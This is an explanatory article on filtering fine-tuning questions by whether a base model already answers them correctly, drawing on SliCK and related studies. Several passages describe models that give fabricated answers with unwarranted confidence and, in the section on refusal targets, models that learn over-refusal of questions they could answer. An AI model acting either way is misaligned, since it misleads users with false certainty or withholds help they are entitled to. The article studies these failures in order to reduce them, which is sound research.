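# Filtering training questions by whether a model already answers them, to avoid teaching hallucination

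## What the filter does and where the idea came from

Developers commonly turn a language model into an assistant by training it further on questions paired with correct answers. Some of those answers will be facts the model did not learn in its earlier training. The correctness filter removes these questions before the further training, so that the model trains only on questions it already answers correctly. The worry is that training a model to state facts it doesn't know will teach it to make answers up.

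Take the question "Who founded Science of Mind?", for which the dataset's answer is Ernest Holmes. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put it to PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, and its top answer was Ernest Holmes under every prompt they tried. To "Where is Benedict located?" the same model replied with Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, and never with the dataset's answer, Hubbard County. A developer using the filter would train on the question about Science of Mind and drop the one about Benedict. The procedure has four steps:

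1. Ask the model each question, usually several times, before fine-tuning it.
2. Grade its answers against the answer in the dataset.
3. Keep the questions that the model passes.
4. Fine-tune the model on those.

The developer decides how many times to ask each question and how many correct answers count as a pass, and the choice can matter a lot. Gekhman and colleagues used a lenient standard, collecting 170 answers per question and counting a question as failed only if all 170 were wrong. Even so, PaLM 2-S failed 36% of the questions in their dataset.

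The test runs on a base model, a language model that has been pre-trained on a large body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Step 4 uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given target answers. The gold answer is the one the dataset records as correct.

The test tries to measure parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its own weights, with no document in the prompt. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, named this kind of task "closed-book question answering", in contrast to tasks where the model receives an article containing the answer or can search for one. A question is labelled "known" if the model passes the test on it and "unknown" if it fails. These labels apply to one model under one test, so the same question can be known to a large model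 and unknown to a small one.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, use "knowledge-aligned SFT" for the wider family of methods that keep training targets within the base model's parametric knowledge. They point out that a factual training example shows the model how to answer (when to reply, in how much detail, how confidently) and also requires particular facts. The filter is the bluntest way to separate the two. It discards the whole example when the model lacks the facts, and relies on the remaining examples to teach the manner of answering.

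### Two errors under one name

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different errors, and evidence about one of them doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

The more familiar error is the fabricated answer, a specific false answer given when the model lacks the true one, such as "Texas" for Benedict. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this error as a plausible but false reply to a question beyond a model's knowledge. They would prefer the model to admit uncertainty or give an answer that stays within its knowledge.

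The other error is factual forgetting, in which fine-tuning makes a model wrongly answer a question that it answered correctly before. For example, PaLM 2-S would be forgetting if it named somebody other than Ernest Holmes after fine-tuning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, define hallucination this way throughout and separate it from errors that come from gaps in pre-training. Gekhman and colleagues used much the same definition two years earlier. They noted that the fact might still be in the weights or might be gone, and they counted both cases together.

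Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy on test questions that shared no people, places or things with the training questions. A model that didn't know the answer about Benedict before fine-tuning still won't know it afterwards, so a fall in accuracy has to come mostly from questions the model used to get right. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure of forgetting but a poor measure of fabrication, because "Texas" and "I don't know" both score zero. If a model started inventing answers to all the unknown questions it had previously declined, its accuracy would not change.

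The original case for worrying about unknown questions is mostly about fabrication.

### The argument from imitation

That argument predates the experiments. Leo Gao (2021) gave a general version in an AI Alignment Forum post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied it to chatbots in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) then wrote it out at length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and credited Schulman with it.

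An annotator writing a training answer either knows the fact or can look it up, so the answer doesn't depend on what the model has stored. SFT is an instance of behavior cloning, which means collecting demonstrations from human experts and training a model to make them as probable as possible. Gao's concern about behavior cloning was that the expert may have information the model lacks. A person with better common sense than the model rarely needs to ask a clarifying question, so a model that copies the person will rarely ask one either, even when it should.

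What does the model do instead of asking? Gao answers with a line of probability theory. Let x be the words of the demonstration and h the hidden fact that the expert had and the model lacks. The best the model can do is to average over the possibilities:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling from the left-hand side is equivalent to drawing a value of h from the model's prior and then writing what an expert who had observed that value would write. So a perfect imitator that lacks the fact picks a candidate and reports it with the expert's confidence. It will, as Gao put it, "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened." The silence bothered Gao most, because a developer who forgets to supply some information gets no warning. The gap can also be one of ability, since a model that is worse than the demonstrator at mental arithmetic will still copy the demonstrator's habit of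 not using a calculator.

Schulman's version is closer to the filter. According to The Decoder, a technology news site that reported on the lecture, Schulman described a pre-trained network as containing a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers from it. If the training data asks for the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to output a fact it already has. If the data asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and "Solo" is not in the graph, the model learns to produce an answer without having one.

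This puzzled some readers, and one asked under Goldberg's notes how training on a true answer could teach a model to lie. Another reader replied with an example. A model trained on the populations of some countries still won't have the figure for a country left out of the training set, but it will have learned to give one. All the training answers are true, but the model may infer from them that it should give a figure even when it doesn't have one.

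Goldberg limited the argument to knowledge-seeking questions, where the answer has to come from the model's own weights. It does not apply when the prompt contains the text to work from, or when the user wants a story. Goldberg distinguished two outcomes of training on a fact the model doesn't know. The model may memorise the question and answer, which does no harm but is little use, because the aim is to answer questions outside the training set. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. The second outcome is awkward for developers, who fine-tune on examples so that the model will generalise.

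Kang and colleagues later described the second outcome in terms of training loss. A model that cannot connect certain questions to their answers can still lower its total loss on them by learning one distribution of replies and using it for all of them. They call this an intelligent "blind guess". Under SFT, the best blind guess is the mix of answers among the unfamiliar examples. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. If a model that has never come across John Estes trains on his birth year, 1987, it can learn to reply with a believable year when asked about other unknown people.

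### A worked example

Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to four towns where a minor politician might have been born. Assume these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that over many questions of this kind, the town given 40% is correct 40% of the time, and likewise for the others. The annotator has looked up each politician and written the name of the right town.

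The SFT loss on one question is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the gold answer. Averaged over many such questions, the loss is lowest, at about 1.28, when the model's probabilities for the four towns match their real frequencies of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. No target in the data is "I don't know", so giving that answer any probability raises the loss. If the model moves a share r of its probability to "I don't know" and shrinks the four towns' probabilities in proportion, the average loss rises by −ln(1 − r). Saying "I don't know" half the time adds 0.69, for a total of 1.97, and the loss grows without limit as r approaches 1.

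The trained model therefore always names a town. If it picks the most likely one, it is wrong 60% of the time. If it samples according to its probabilities, it is right with probability 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so it is wrong 70% of the time.

The model's probabilities in this example are good, and training did not make them worse. Anyone who could inspect them would see that the model is uncertain, but a user sees only the name of one town, stated as flatly as the model would state the capital of France.

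Gao and Goldberg both looked to reinforcement learning for a remedy, because it scores the model's own answers and so can penalize wrong guesses. In one of the scoring schemes that Kang and colleagues tried, a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 3, and declining earns 0. Naming the most likely town, which has a 40% chance of being right, would then earn 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1 on average, which is worse than declining. A guess beats declining only when its chance of being right is above 60%. In another of their schemes, declining also lost 3 points, which makes guessing the better policy again. The remedy therefore depends on the scoring, and reinforcement learning with a careless reward would teach the same habit as SFT.

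### When the targets are refusals

Conversely, suppose the model gives 97% probability to the correct town, but the training target is "I don't know". The loss falls as probability moves from the correct answer to the refusal. After enough examples like this, the model may learn to withhold facts it could have stated, which is called over-refusal.

Human annotators with a search engine will seldom produce such targets, but other models will. Goldberg raised the problem for developers who train a public base model on replies written by one of OpenAI's GPT models, a cheap and popular method at the time. The GPT model's refusals reflect what it doesn't know, but the public model lacks different knowledge. If the GPT model answers with a fact that the public model lacks, the public model learns to guess. The public model also learns to refuse questions it could answer, because the GPT model refused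 them. According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more because they would learn to guess in this way.

The four-step filter handles refusals badly. If a developer treats "I don't know" as the gold answer, a base model that never produces those words fails the question every time, whether or not it has learned the fact. The filter then removes every refusal from the dataset, including the justified ones.

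### From the argument to the filter

None of the three proposed filtering. Goldberg argues for reinforcement learning on the premise that nobody can tell what a model knows, so the training data will inevitably include questions whose answers it doesn't know. According to The Decoder, Schulman described the same obstacle in his lecture. He said fine-tuning should stay within the network's knowledge, but the people who write the data usually can't tell what that is. Gao considered putting everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, so that the model would know it too, but judged this impractical.

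The filter depends on that premise being wrong. A developer can't tell what a model knows by inspecting its weights, but can ask it questions and grade the replies, which may be good enough for short factual answers. Gekhman and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama 3 team took up this idea, aligning its instruction-tuning examples with what the models had learned in pre-training.

Whether filtering is worth the trouble has to be tested, because the argument from imitation leaves two questions open. The first is whether a real model trained on an answer it doesn't know will memorise that answer or generalise from it. The second is why training on unknown facts would make a model forget known ones, for which the argument gives no obvious reason. In the worked example, a model that puts 97% probability on the right town loses nothing by continuing to name it, however many unknown towns it also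 trains on. If fine-tuning on unknown facts does damage known ones, some mechanism must cause this, and Kaplan and colleagues treat behavior cloning as only one of three candidate explanations.

One reader of Goldberg's notes objected that when fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, the model learns the new fact much as it would during pre-training, without necessarily learning to guess. Another read a chart in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as showing that models hallucinated less after SFT than before it. That comparison measures the effect of the whole SFT stage, so I don't think it is much evidence about the effect of unknown questions.

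 A fair test has to hold the rest of the training data fixed and change only the share of unknown questions.

Even a perfect filter would leave some fabrication in place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that false statements already arise in pre-training, wherever a model cannot distinguish them from facts, and that most benchmarks then favour guessing over admitting uncertainty. The filter addresses neither cause. It also adds nothing to the training data, and the remaining questions all have confident answers as their targets. A model trained on them therefore gets no examples of declining to answer, and only an experiment can show what it will do when a user asks about Benedict.

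## Testing whether the model already knows an answer

The share of questions that a model "knows" depends heavily on how the developer tests it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, leaving out questions that a model got right every time. On average, a model's top answer was correct for 21% of the questions, while at least one of 1,000 answers was correct for 44%. A developer who kept only the questions a model "knows" would discard 79% of this dataset under the first test and 56% under the second.

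Besides the number of answers and the pass mark, the developer has to choose the model to test, the prompt, the sampling temperature and the grader.

### Which model to test

The right model to test is the one about to be trained, at the checkpoint where training will start, rather than the teacher, the stronger model that often writes the training answers. Even models from the same family can differ a lot in what they know. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested which of 2,150 Wikipedia facts each of 13 models had stored. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the 27-billion-parameter model lacked 23% of the facts and the 1-billion-parameter model lacked 85%, so at least 62% of the facts were in the larger model but missing from the smaller one. A developer who tested the larger model and trained the smaller one would keep many of the questions the filter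 should remove.

### The four SliCK categories

The best-documented test is SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman and colleagues built in 2024 for their experiments with PaLM 2-S. Because this was a base model, they used a 4-shot prompt, which puts four solved questions before each new one. The solved questions all had the same form as the new one, so a question about one person's occupation came after four about other people's. These examples showed the model what kind of answer to give without revealing the fact being tested.

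For each question, the researchers used ten such prompts, each with different random examples. They collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, which corresponds to a temperature of 0. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a lower temperature favours the likelier tokens. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. This produced 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, and more than 15 million answers to label the whole dataset.

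From these answers they estimated a quantity called P_Correct(q, a; M, T). It is the probability that model M, given random examples and decoding at temperature T, answers question q with the gold answer a. The fraction of correct greedy answers estimates it for T = 0, and the fraction of correct sampled answers estimates it for T > 0. Four categories follow:

| Category | Definition | Example (gold answer) | Answers from PaLM 2-S | Share of dataset |
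|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct = 1 at T = 0 | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Every greedy answer is Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | P_Correct between 0 and 1 at T = 0 | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy answers include Punta Gorda and Belmopan | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct = 0 at T = 0, but above 0 at T > 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy answers include film director and actor; some samples are journalist | 17% |
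| Unknown | P_Correct = 0 at T = 0 and at T > 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | No answer is Hubbard County | 36% |

The dataset is EntityQuestions, a collection of questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The first three categories count as known, so removing only Unknown questions keeps 64% of the dataset. Requiring at least one correct greedy answer keeps 47%, and requiring all ten to be correct keeps 24%.

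When Kaplan and colleagues applied SliCK to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, they kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions and discarded the two categories in between. This gives a clean contrast for an experiment, but a developer assembling a training set has to decide what to do with the borderline questions.

### How many answers to collect

Suppose a model states a fact in 2% of its samples. If samples are independent, the chance that the fact appears in none of 160 samples is 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 4%. The table gives this chance for other rates and numbers of samples.

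| Share of samples stating the fact | 1 sample | 8 samples | 160 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 43% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 2% | 98% | 85% | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 85% | 37% |

Samples that share a prompt are not independent, because some prompts elicit a fact and others don't. Suppose only one prompt in ten works for a given fact, and the model states the fact in 20% of samples under such a prompt, for an average rate of 2%. A developer who draws all 160 samples under one random prompt will miss the fact about 90% of the time. Drawing sixteen samples under each of ten random prompts lowers this to about 36%, which is still far above the 4% expected if all 160 samples were independent.

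Temperature changes how often each answer appears. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. Suppose the answer is one token long, and the model gives 10% to the right answer and 90% to a wrong one. At a temperature of 1, the right answer appears in 10% of samples. At 0.5, it appears in 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2%, and there is a 14% chance that none of 160 samples contains it. *Inside-Out* and Calderon and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so "never correct" is a stricter finding there than in SliCK for the same number of samples.

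Sampling more answers brings diminishing returns. When Gekhman and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from Mistral 7B for *Inside-Out*, the last 200 added only 0.3% to the total probability of the answers collected on questions about who wrote a book.

### Lucky guesses

Collecting more answers also gives the model more chances to guess correctly. Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The model knows the answers to 600 of them and gets those right 95% of the time. It guesses on the other 400 and is right 25% of the time.

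With one trial per question, the filter keeps 570 known questions and 100 lucky guesses. That is 670 in total, of which 15% are guesses. If the developer requires three independent passes, the filter keeps about 520 questions and only 1% of them are guesses, but it loses some 86 known questions instead of 30. Other rules give other trade-offs:

| Rule | Known questions kept (of 600) | Lucky guesses kept (of 400) | Guesses among those kept |
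|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 1 trial | 570 | 100 | 15% |
| Right in 3 trials out of 3 | 514 | 6 | 1% |
| Right in at least 5 trials out of 8 | 600 | 11 | 2% |
| Right in at least 1 trial out of 8 | 600 | 360 | 38% |

The third rule, which Calderon and colleagues used for most purposes, requires more than half of eight answers to be correct. In this example, it loses almost no known questions and lets through nearly as few guesses as requiring three correct answers in a row. However, it often rejects facts that the model recalls only sometimes. A fact recalled in 30% of trials would pass about 6% of the time. The fourth rule resembles SliCK's, which requires only one correct answer in 170 and would let through almost every guess on four-option questions.

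All of this assumes independent trials, but greedy decoding involves no chance, so three greedy runs on the same prompt return the same answer and amount to one trial. A rule requiring three passes would then keep all 100 lucky guesses. Changing the examples in the prompt, as SliCK does, helps only where it changes the guess. If a model answers "Poland" for every unfamiliar village with a Slavic name, it will be right about every such village in Poland under all ten prompts, and SliCK will label those questions HighlyKnown. Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options in their multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer appeared in each position twice in eight trials. A model that always picks option B would then score two out of eight.

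Open questions are harder to guess, but some have few plausible answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues sorted EntityQuestions' 24 question types by whether a model could easily guess the answer and whether the question had a single well-defined answer. Of the 12 types in SliCK's training data, only those about a person's spouse, child and record label were both hard to guess and well defined. Four were easy to guess: two about countries, one about capitals and one about musical genres. PaLM 2-S failed between 5% and 26% of the questions in those four types, and between 37% and 54% in each of the other eight. The lower failure rates could come from lucky guesses or from better knowledge of countries and capitals, and the counts alone don't show which. Either way, the filter would change the mix of the training data by removing more than half the questions about record labels and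 almost none about which country a place is in.

### Grading the answers

SliCK accepts an answer only if it matches the gold answer exactly, so the answers it accepts are safe, but it also rejects some good ones. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the gold answer, and four differed from it in specificity.

Exact matching looks much worse in *Inside-Out*, where it recognized only 19% of correct answers about manufacturers, 20% about spouses, 35% about authors and 40% about record labels. The two results are compatible because the models in *Inside-Out* produced about 60 wrong answers for every correct one, so most rejected answers can be wrong even if exact matching rejects most of the correct ones. The totals suggest that the researchers counted each distinct wording once. If so, exact matching probably misjudged a smaller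 share of individual samples.

Exact matching can wrongly label an answer as unknown to the model. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B sometimes answered "Volvo", which is correct. But it never gave the gold answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples, so exact matching would mark all 1,000 answers as wrong.

Exact wording matters more when the threshold for counting a question as known is strict. SliCK's lenient threshold requires only one exactly worded answer in 170, and the solved examples in the prompt make the model more likely to use the dataset's wording. Under the strict threshold, a question can't be classed as HighlyKnown if the model answers "Volvo" every time but the dataset words the answer differently.

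The usual remedy is to have a second language model compare each answer with the gold one. *Inside-Out* used Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model from a different family than those under test, and had it follow a fixed series of steps. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that it caught practically all correct answers and that 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were right, depending on the type of question. To save computation, they ran it only on answers that exact matching had rejected. The choice among strong graders may not matter much, since Calderon and colleagues found 98.2% agreement between graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

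Graders also need a rule for answers that are neither right nor wrong. Calderon and colleagues excluded partly correct answers and refusals from the score, which is c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i is the number of incorrect ones. The excluded answers made up less than 5% of their data. But this formula could mislead for a model that often declines to answer, because one correct answer and seven refusals would score 100%. A developer with such a model should probably count refusals as failures.

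No grader can fix a vague question. Gekhman and colleagues removed the questions in EntityQuestions that listed more than one correct answer, about 4% of them, but kept "Where is Benedict located?", whose listed answer is Hubbard County. That county is in Minnesota, so a model that answered "Minnesota" would be correct but marked wrong.

### Wrong gold answers

A model sometimes disagrees with a training answer because the answer is wrong. Chen and Mueller (2024), in *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found early evidence that such disagreement can expose these errors. They corrupted 20% of the target answers in three datasets, then had the model they were about to train score every example. The score depended on both how well the model's own answers agreed with the target and whether the model judged the target correct when asked. They discarded the lower-scoring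 half of each dataset, a step they named Auto-Filter, and fine-tuned on the rest.

On a version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, this raised accuracy from 50% to 60% for Llama 2 and from 65% to 82% for GPT-3.5. On a dataset of emails, GPT-3.5 gained about four points and Llama 2 lost one. The SQuAD prompts included the passage containing the answer, so a low score there was more likely to come from a bad target than from a fact missing from the model's weights.

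The correctness filter removes questions with wrong gold answers as well as questions the model can't answer, so an improvement after filtering could come from removing either. Auto-Filter was also wasteful, because it discarded half of the examples when only a fifth had deliberately corrupted targets. At least 60% of the discarded examples therefore had unaltered targets.

A stronger model can help find flawed questions, even though it is the wrong model for deciding what the model being trained knows. After building their benchmark, Calderon and colleagues picked out 237 facts for which four strong models all failed the same question, and checked them by hand. They rejected 43, or 18%, as low quality, even though the dataset had already gone through several rounds of automatic checking. A developer could run a similar check on failed questions before concluding that the model lacks the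 facts.

### The wording and the setting

Rewording a question seems to have little effect on a model's overall performance. Calderon and colleagues asked about each fact in language close to Wikipedia's and again in a more conversational style. They ran 104 statistical tests across their 13 models and found no significant effect of phrasing. However, the tests compared only overall performance, so they would not detect a rewording that changed some answers from wrong to right and about as many from right to wrong.

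Reversing a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. A model that can name the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again may fail to name the band when given the bassist. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74% when the question reversed it. A developer should therefore test each question in the direction used in the training data.

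The text around the question can also change the result. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5, then asked them again in two new settings. In one, a child wanted help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, were taking a test, and the text contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes. Out of up to 20,000 selected questions per model, most models got more than 1,000 wrong in the new settings.

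Of the questions a model got wrong in at least one of the two settings, it got only 30% to 50% wrong in both. The models were also sometimes confident when wrong, with 10% to 40% of errors having a certainty above the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Before counting errors, the researchers removed 10% to 45% of the apparent ones, using deliberately harsh rules to exclude correct answers that exact matching had rejected.

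A pass under a bare question-and-answer prompt is weaker evidence about how the model will do in a long conversation. It makes sense to test with a prompt that resembles the training data. A single claim from a long answer needs its own prompt, as does a question that comes with documents. The prompt should also encourage an answer, since a model that declines will fail questions it could have got right. In *Inside-Out*, the prompt for Llama and Mistral allowed the reply "None" but urged the model to try its best. The same prompt worked poorly for Gemma, so the researchers wrote another.

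### Facts a model holds but does not state

To check SliCK's labels, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on various mixes of questions and tested it on facts that were not in those mixes. If the model really doesn't know the answer to a test question, it should still get it wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. On HighlyKnown questions they scored 95% or more, provided training stopped early.

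They also compared SliCK with P(True), a method that needs less compute. It shows the model a question with its gold answer and measures the probability the model assigns to "True". When both methods labelled the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the questions labelled by P(True) than of those labelled by SliCK. SliCK's Unknown label was less reliable with fewer than ten prompts. They described the comparison with P(True) as preliminary, and it covers only one model.

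The Volvo question suggests one reason P(True) can mislead. Gemma 2 9B gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a score of 0.98. A developer who looked only at the score for the gold answer would conclude that the model knew it.

SliCK's check can't distinguish facts the model lacks from facts it has stored but can't produce. The check shows that questions which fail the test usually keep failing, which one would expect in either case. To look for such stored facts, *Inside-Out* trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model processes a question and a candidate answer, and estimates whether the answer is correct. *Inside-Out* then used the probe to rank the gold answer against all the wrong answers the model had produced.

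On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the gold answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. That share fell to 7.2% after excluding questions where another wording of the correct answer appeared in the samples or the model gave the gold answer a probability of 1% or more. So for about one in eight of the questions the model never answered correctly, the probe could still identify the right answer from the model's activations.

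If the probe was detecting how likely the model was to produce an answer, that bias should have worked against this result, because the gold answers in question were extremely unlikely. The researchers had trained the probe with the model's top answer as the correct example and a high-temperature sample as the wrong one, which would teach it to prefer likely answers.

Calderon and colleagues tested for stored facts without examining the model's internals. They gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If it succeeded in more than half of eight attempts at either task, they counted the fact as encoded. They counted a fact as known only if the model met the same threshold on each of four questions without that text, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed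 to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. Requiring the model to pass all four questions makes these failures look more common than a single-question test would.

A large model's failure to answer a question may therefore be weak evidence that the fact is missing from its weights. Failure is stronger evidence in a small model, since the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model lacked most of the facts. Large models have the most trouble recalling rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the encoded facts, it recalled 85% in the first group and 63% in the second. A filter based on recall would remove many obscure facts that the model had stored.

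Reasoning before answering recovers some correct answers that a model misses when it answers directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models with written reasoning switched on and off, collecting up to 100 answers per question in each mode. With reasoning on, the models found correct answers to more questions, and for Qwen3-32B on one dataset the number nearly doubled. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra.

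When the researchers replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on EntityQuestions still rose to 55%, from 46% with reasoning off, so part of the benefit seems to come from the extra computation. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that the models needed the instruction to do their best at recall.

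A question can thus be unknown with reasoning off and known with it on. If the training answers are short and contain no reasoning, it seems right to test with reasoning off, because the model will have to produce them that way. A fact that the model has stored but can't recall then counts as unknown. The argument from imitation also supports counting it as unknown, since a model that can't get from the question to the answer can only learn to guess. But training on such a question might instead teach the model to recall what it has stored, in which case the filter would remove some of the most useful examples. None of these studies of hidden knowledge tested this by fine-tuning a model on such facts.

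## What happens when unknown questions are removed

Removing unknown questions makes almost no difference if training stops early, but it prevents a large loss of accuracy if training continues for a long time. The main evidence comes from the 2024 study that introduced SliCK. Gekhman and colleagues sorted the questions into SliCK's four categories, then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on many versions of one dataset.

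### The removal experiment

The researchers picked 12 of the 24 question types in EntityQuestions at random. Every training set had 6,142 questions, and the Unknown share ranged from 0% to 100%. Each question type had the same Unknown share as the whole set, so changing that share did not change the mix of question types.

Each model trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, and by the last one it answered every training question correctly. After each epoch, the researchers measured accuracy on a development set, a separate group of questions used only for monitoring. Early stopping means keeping the model from the epoch with the best development accuracy, which here came after 5 to 10 epochs.

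Accuracy on the test questions fell as the share of Unknown questions rose, and longer training usually made the fall steeper. But this alone doesn't show that Unknown questions do harm, because each one added to a training set of fixed size replaces a known one. The model may have done worse simply because it had fewer known questions to learn from.

To separate these explanations, the researchers deleted the Unknown questions from each set without replacing them. A set that was 25% Unknown shrank to about 4,600 questions, all known. Deleting the Unknown questions is the same as applying the correctness filter with SliCK's lenient pass mark.

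With early stopping, removing the Unknown questions barely changed accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets were much less accurate than models trained on the filtered sets, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown questions. Models trained on the filtered sets had nearly the same accuracy after 50 epochs as with early stopping. Having fewer training steps on the smaller sets can't fully explain this, because a model trained on a full-sized set with no Unknown questions also lost little accuracy. Learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower led to the same conclusions.

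### Why the stopping point matters

PaLM 2-S learned the answers to Unknown questions much more slowly than the answers to known ones. At the early stopping point, it gave the training answer to most of the known questions but to only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Unknown questions seem to do little damage until the model learns their answers.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression. Let K be the number of known questions the model has fitted, divided by the size of the training set, and let U be the same fraction for Unknown questions. Then:

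Test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

They estimated the three numbers from the accuracy of every model after every epoch, and the equation accounts for 86% of the variation.

In a training set with 3,071 known and 3,071 Unknown questions, K is 0.5 and U is 0 once the model has fitted all the known questions and none of the Unknown ones. The predicted accuracy is then 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.55%. Once the model has fitted the Unknown questions as well, U is also 0.5 and the prediction drops by 4.15 points, to 36.4%. The real model scored 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both predictions are more than two points too low, but the predicted drop is very close to the real drop of 4.2 points.

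If the developer deletes the Unknown half, U stays at 0 however long training lasts. K should still be 0.5, because the model has the same 3,071 known questions to learn from. Dividing by the smaller dataset size would give K = 1 and predict a jump to 44.2%, which contradicts the finding that deletion barely matters at early stopping. To reach 44.2%, the developer would have to replace the deleted questions with 3,071 new known ones. So if more known questions are available, replacing the unknown ones is probably better than just deleting them.

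The damage also reached question types that were absent from training. The researchers tested seven such types, including who founded an organisation and who wrote a book. They excluded five others, such as place of death, because they were too similar to training types such as place of birth. On the seven unseen types the equation became 36.2 + 3.2K − 3.0U. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the types used in training. Fitting unknown facts about where places are can make a model worse at naming founders. A developer who tests only on the training topics will therefore miss part of the harm.

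Early stopping adds almost no work and needs no test of what the model knows, but it assumes that one stopping point suits the whole training set. Gekhman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning often mixes many tasks with different best stopping points, which may make early stopping less effective. For example, if a model must train longer to learn a difficult format, it will also have time to fit the unknown facts. The filter is most useful in cases like this.

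### Which known questions to keep

A developer who keeps only the questions that the model always gets right, to be safe, filters too strictly. The researchers also trained PaLM 2-S on several sets of 6,142 questions. Each set came from a single SliCK category, except for one that had the natural mix of categories and was about a third Unknown. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly. The four category columns show results at early stopping.

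| Training set | All, early stopping | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | All, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 35.4 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 25.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 41.8 |

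Training on MaybeKnown questions gave a test accuracy 3.1 points higher than training on HighlyKnown ones. Both models answered nearly all the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, so their scores there could differ only slightly. On the MaybeKnown test questions, accuracy was 69.9% after MaybeKnown training and 60.1% after HighlyKnown training. These questions made up about a quarter of the test set, so they account for roughly 2.5 of the 3.1 points.

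One plausible reason is that a HighlyKnown question gives the model little to learn beyond the answer format. Training on MaybeKnown questions, where the model's answer varies with the prompt, may teach it to choose the right answer more often. The experiment shows that MaybeKnown examples help with other MaybeKnown facts, but not how.

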